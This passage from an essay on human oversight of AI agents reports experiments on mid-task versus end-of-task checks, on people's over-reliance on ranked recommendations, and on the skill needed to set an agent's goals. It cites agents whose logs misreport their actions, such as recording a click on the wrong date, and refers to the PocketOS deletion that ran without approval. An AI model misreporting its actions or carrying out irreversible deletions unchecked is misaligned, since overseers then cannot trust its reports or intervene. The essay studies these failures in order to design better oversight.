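The researchers then compared these checks with a single check at the end. The 48 participants, recruited from a university, supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. The researchers planted the errors, basing them on real agents' failures.

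| | Change in average completion time with checks during the task |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 13.5% shorter |
| Shopping | 17.4% shorter |
| Image editing | 7.5% shorter |
| Cooking game | 15.6% shorter |
| Error early in the task | About 29% shorter |
| Error in the middle | About 2% shorter |
| Error late in the task | 4.5% longer |

On average, a task took 229 seconds instead of 265. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checks during the task and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most did not find the extra checks disruptive. One participant said checking only at the end was confusing because they didn't know which step to look at.

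The checks clearly helped when an agent went wrong early, but the 13.5% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Every trial in the main comparison contained an error. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those down. Current agents also make fewer mistakes than the simulated ones, which went wrong in 7% to 12.5% of steps. An agent that went wrong in 1% of steps would finish a 16-step task without an error 85% of the time.

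Most of the time saved also came from the agent having less work to redo. Diagnosis took people about 22 seconds per task on average, so the 17% reduction saved them roughly four seconds, and they spent more time on the checks themselves. Participants were watching throughout, so the experiment leaves out the time someone needs to put aside other work and remember what the agent was doing. For a person supervising three agents, that time could easily exceed the 36 seconds saved.

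Each check did become easier, taking 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to consider. This may be the more lasting benefit, since a person is more likely to understand what the agent did when checking ten steps than when facing a hundred at once.

### Attention, skill and time

Offering people a level of control doesn't ensure that they pay enough attention to use it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people had to match friendly units with enemy targets in a simulated battle. Some received only relevant facts, such as distances. Others received a ranked list of every option, the best three options, or a single recommendation.

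Good advice made decisions faster and more accurate. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply for everyone who had received recommendations, even those who could see every option in a list, but not for those who had received only facts. The drop was larger when the advice was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people relied on it more. So a list of alternatives gave people little protection once the software had ranked the options. This is a problem for agents that present a recommended plan with several others below it. An agent that listed the facts about each folder before suggesting what to delete might get better corrections, though this would take the user more time.

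Even attentive people can miss an agent's errors when it describes its actions wrongly. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' pilot was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. For example, an entry recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot beside it showed 9 July selected. Participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. Some had noticed a problem in the cooking game but expected the agent to fix it later.

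Each level also requires its own skill. People can get out of practice at manual control, but stating goals takes skill too. Only one or two people on the Remote Agent team could write its goals, a task that Bernard and colleagues call a "black art", and they wanted simpler tools so that ordinary mission staff could do it. AI agents have largely solved that problem by accepting everyday language. But people can now direct work they could never do themselves, and a button to take over does little to help them.

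Time is the hardest of the three to restore. More levels of control can help if one of them is faster, as the heading dial is, or if the system waits for an answer before it acts. At PocketOS, an editable plan, a pause button and a way to send messages would have been useless once the command had gone out. If the system had required approval before the deletion, Crane would have had as long as he needed, provided that he read the request.
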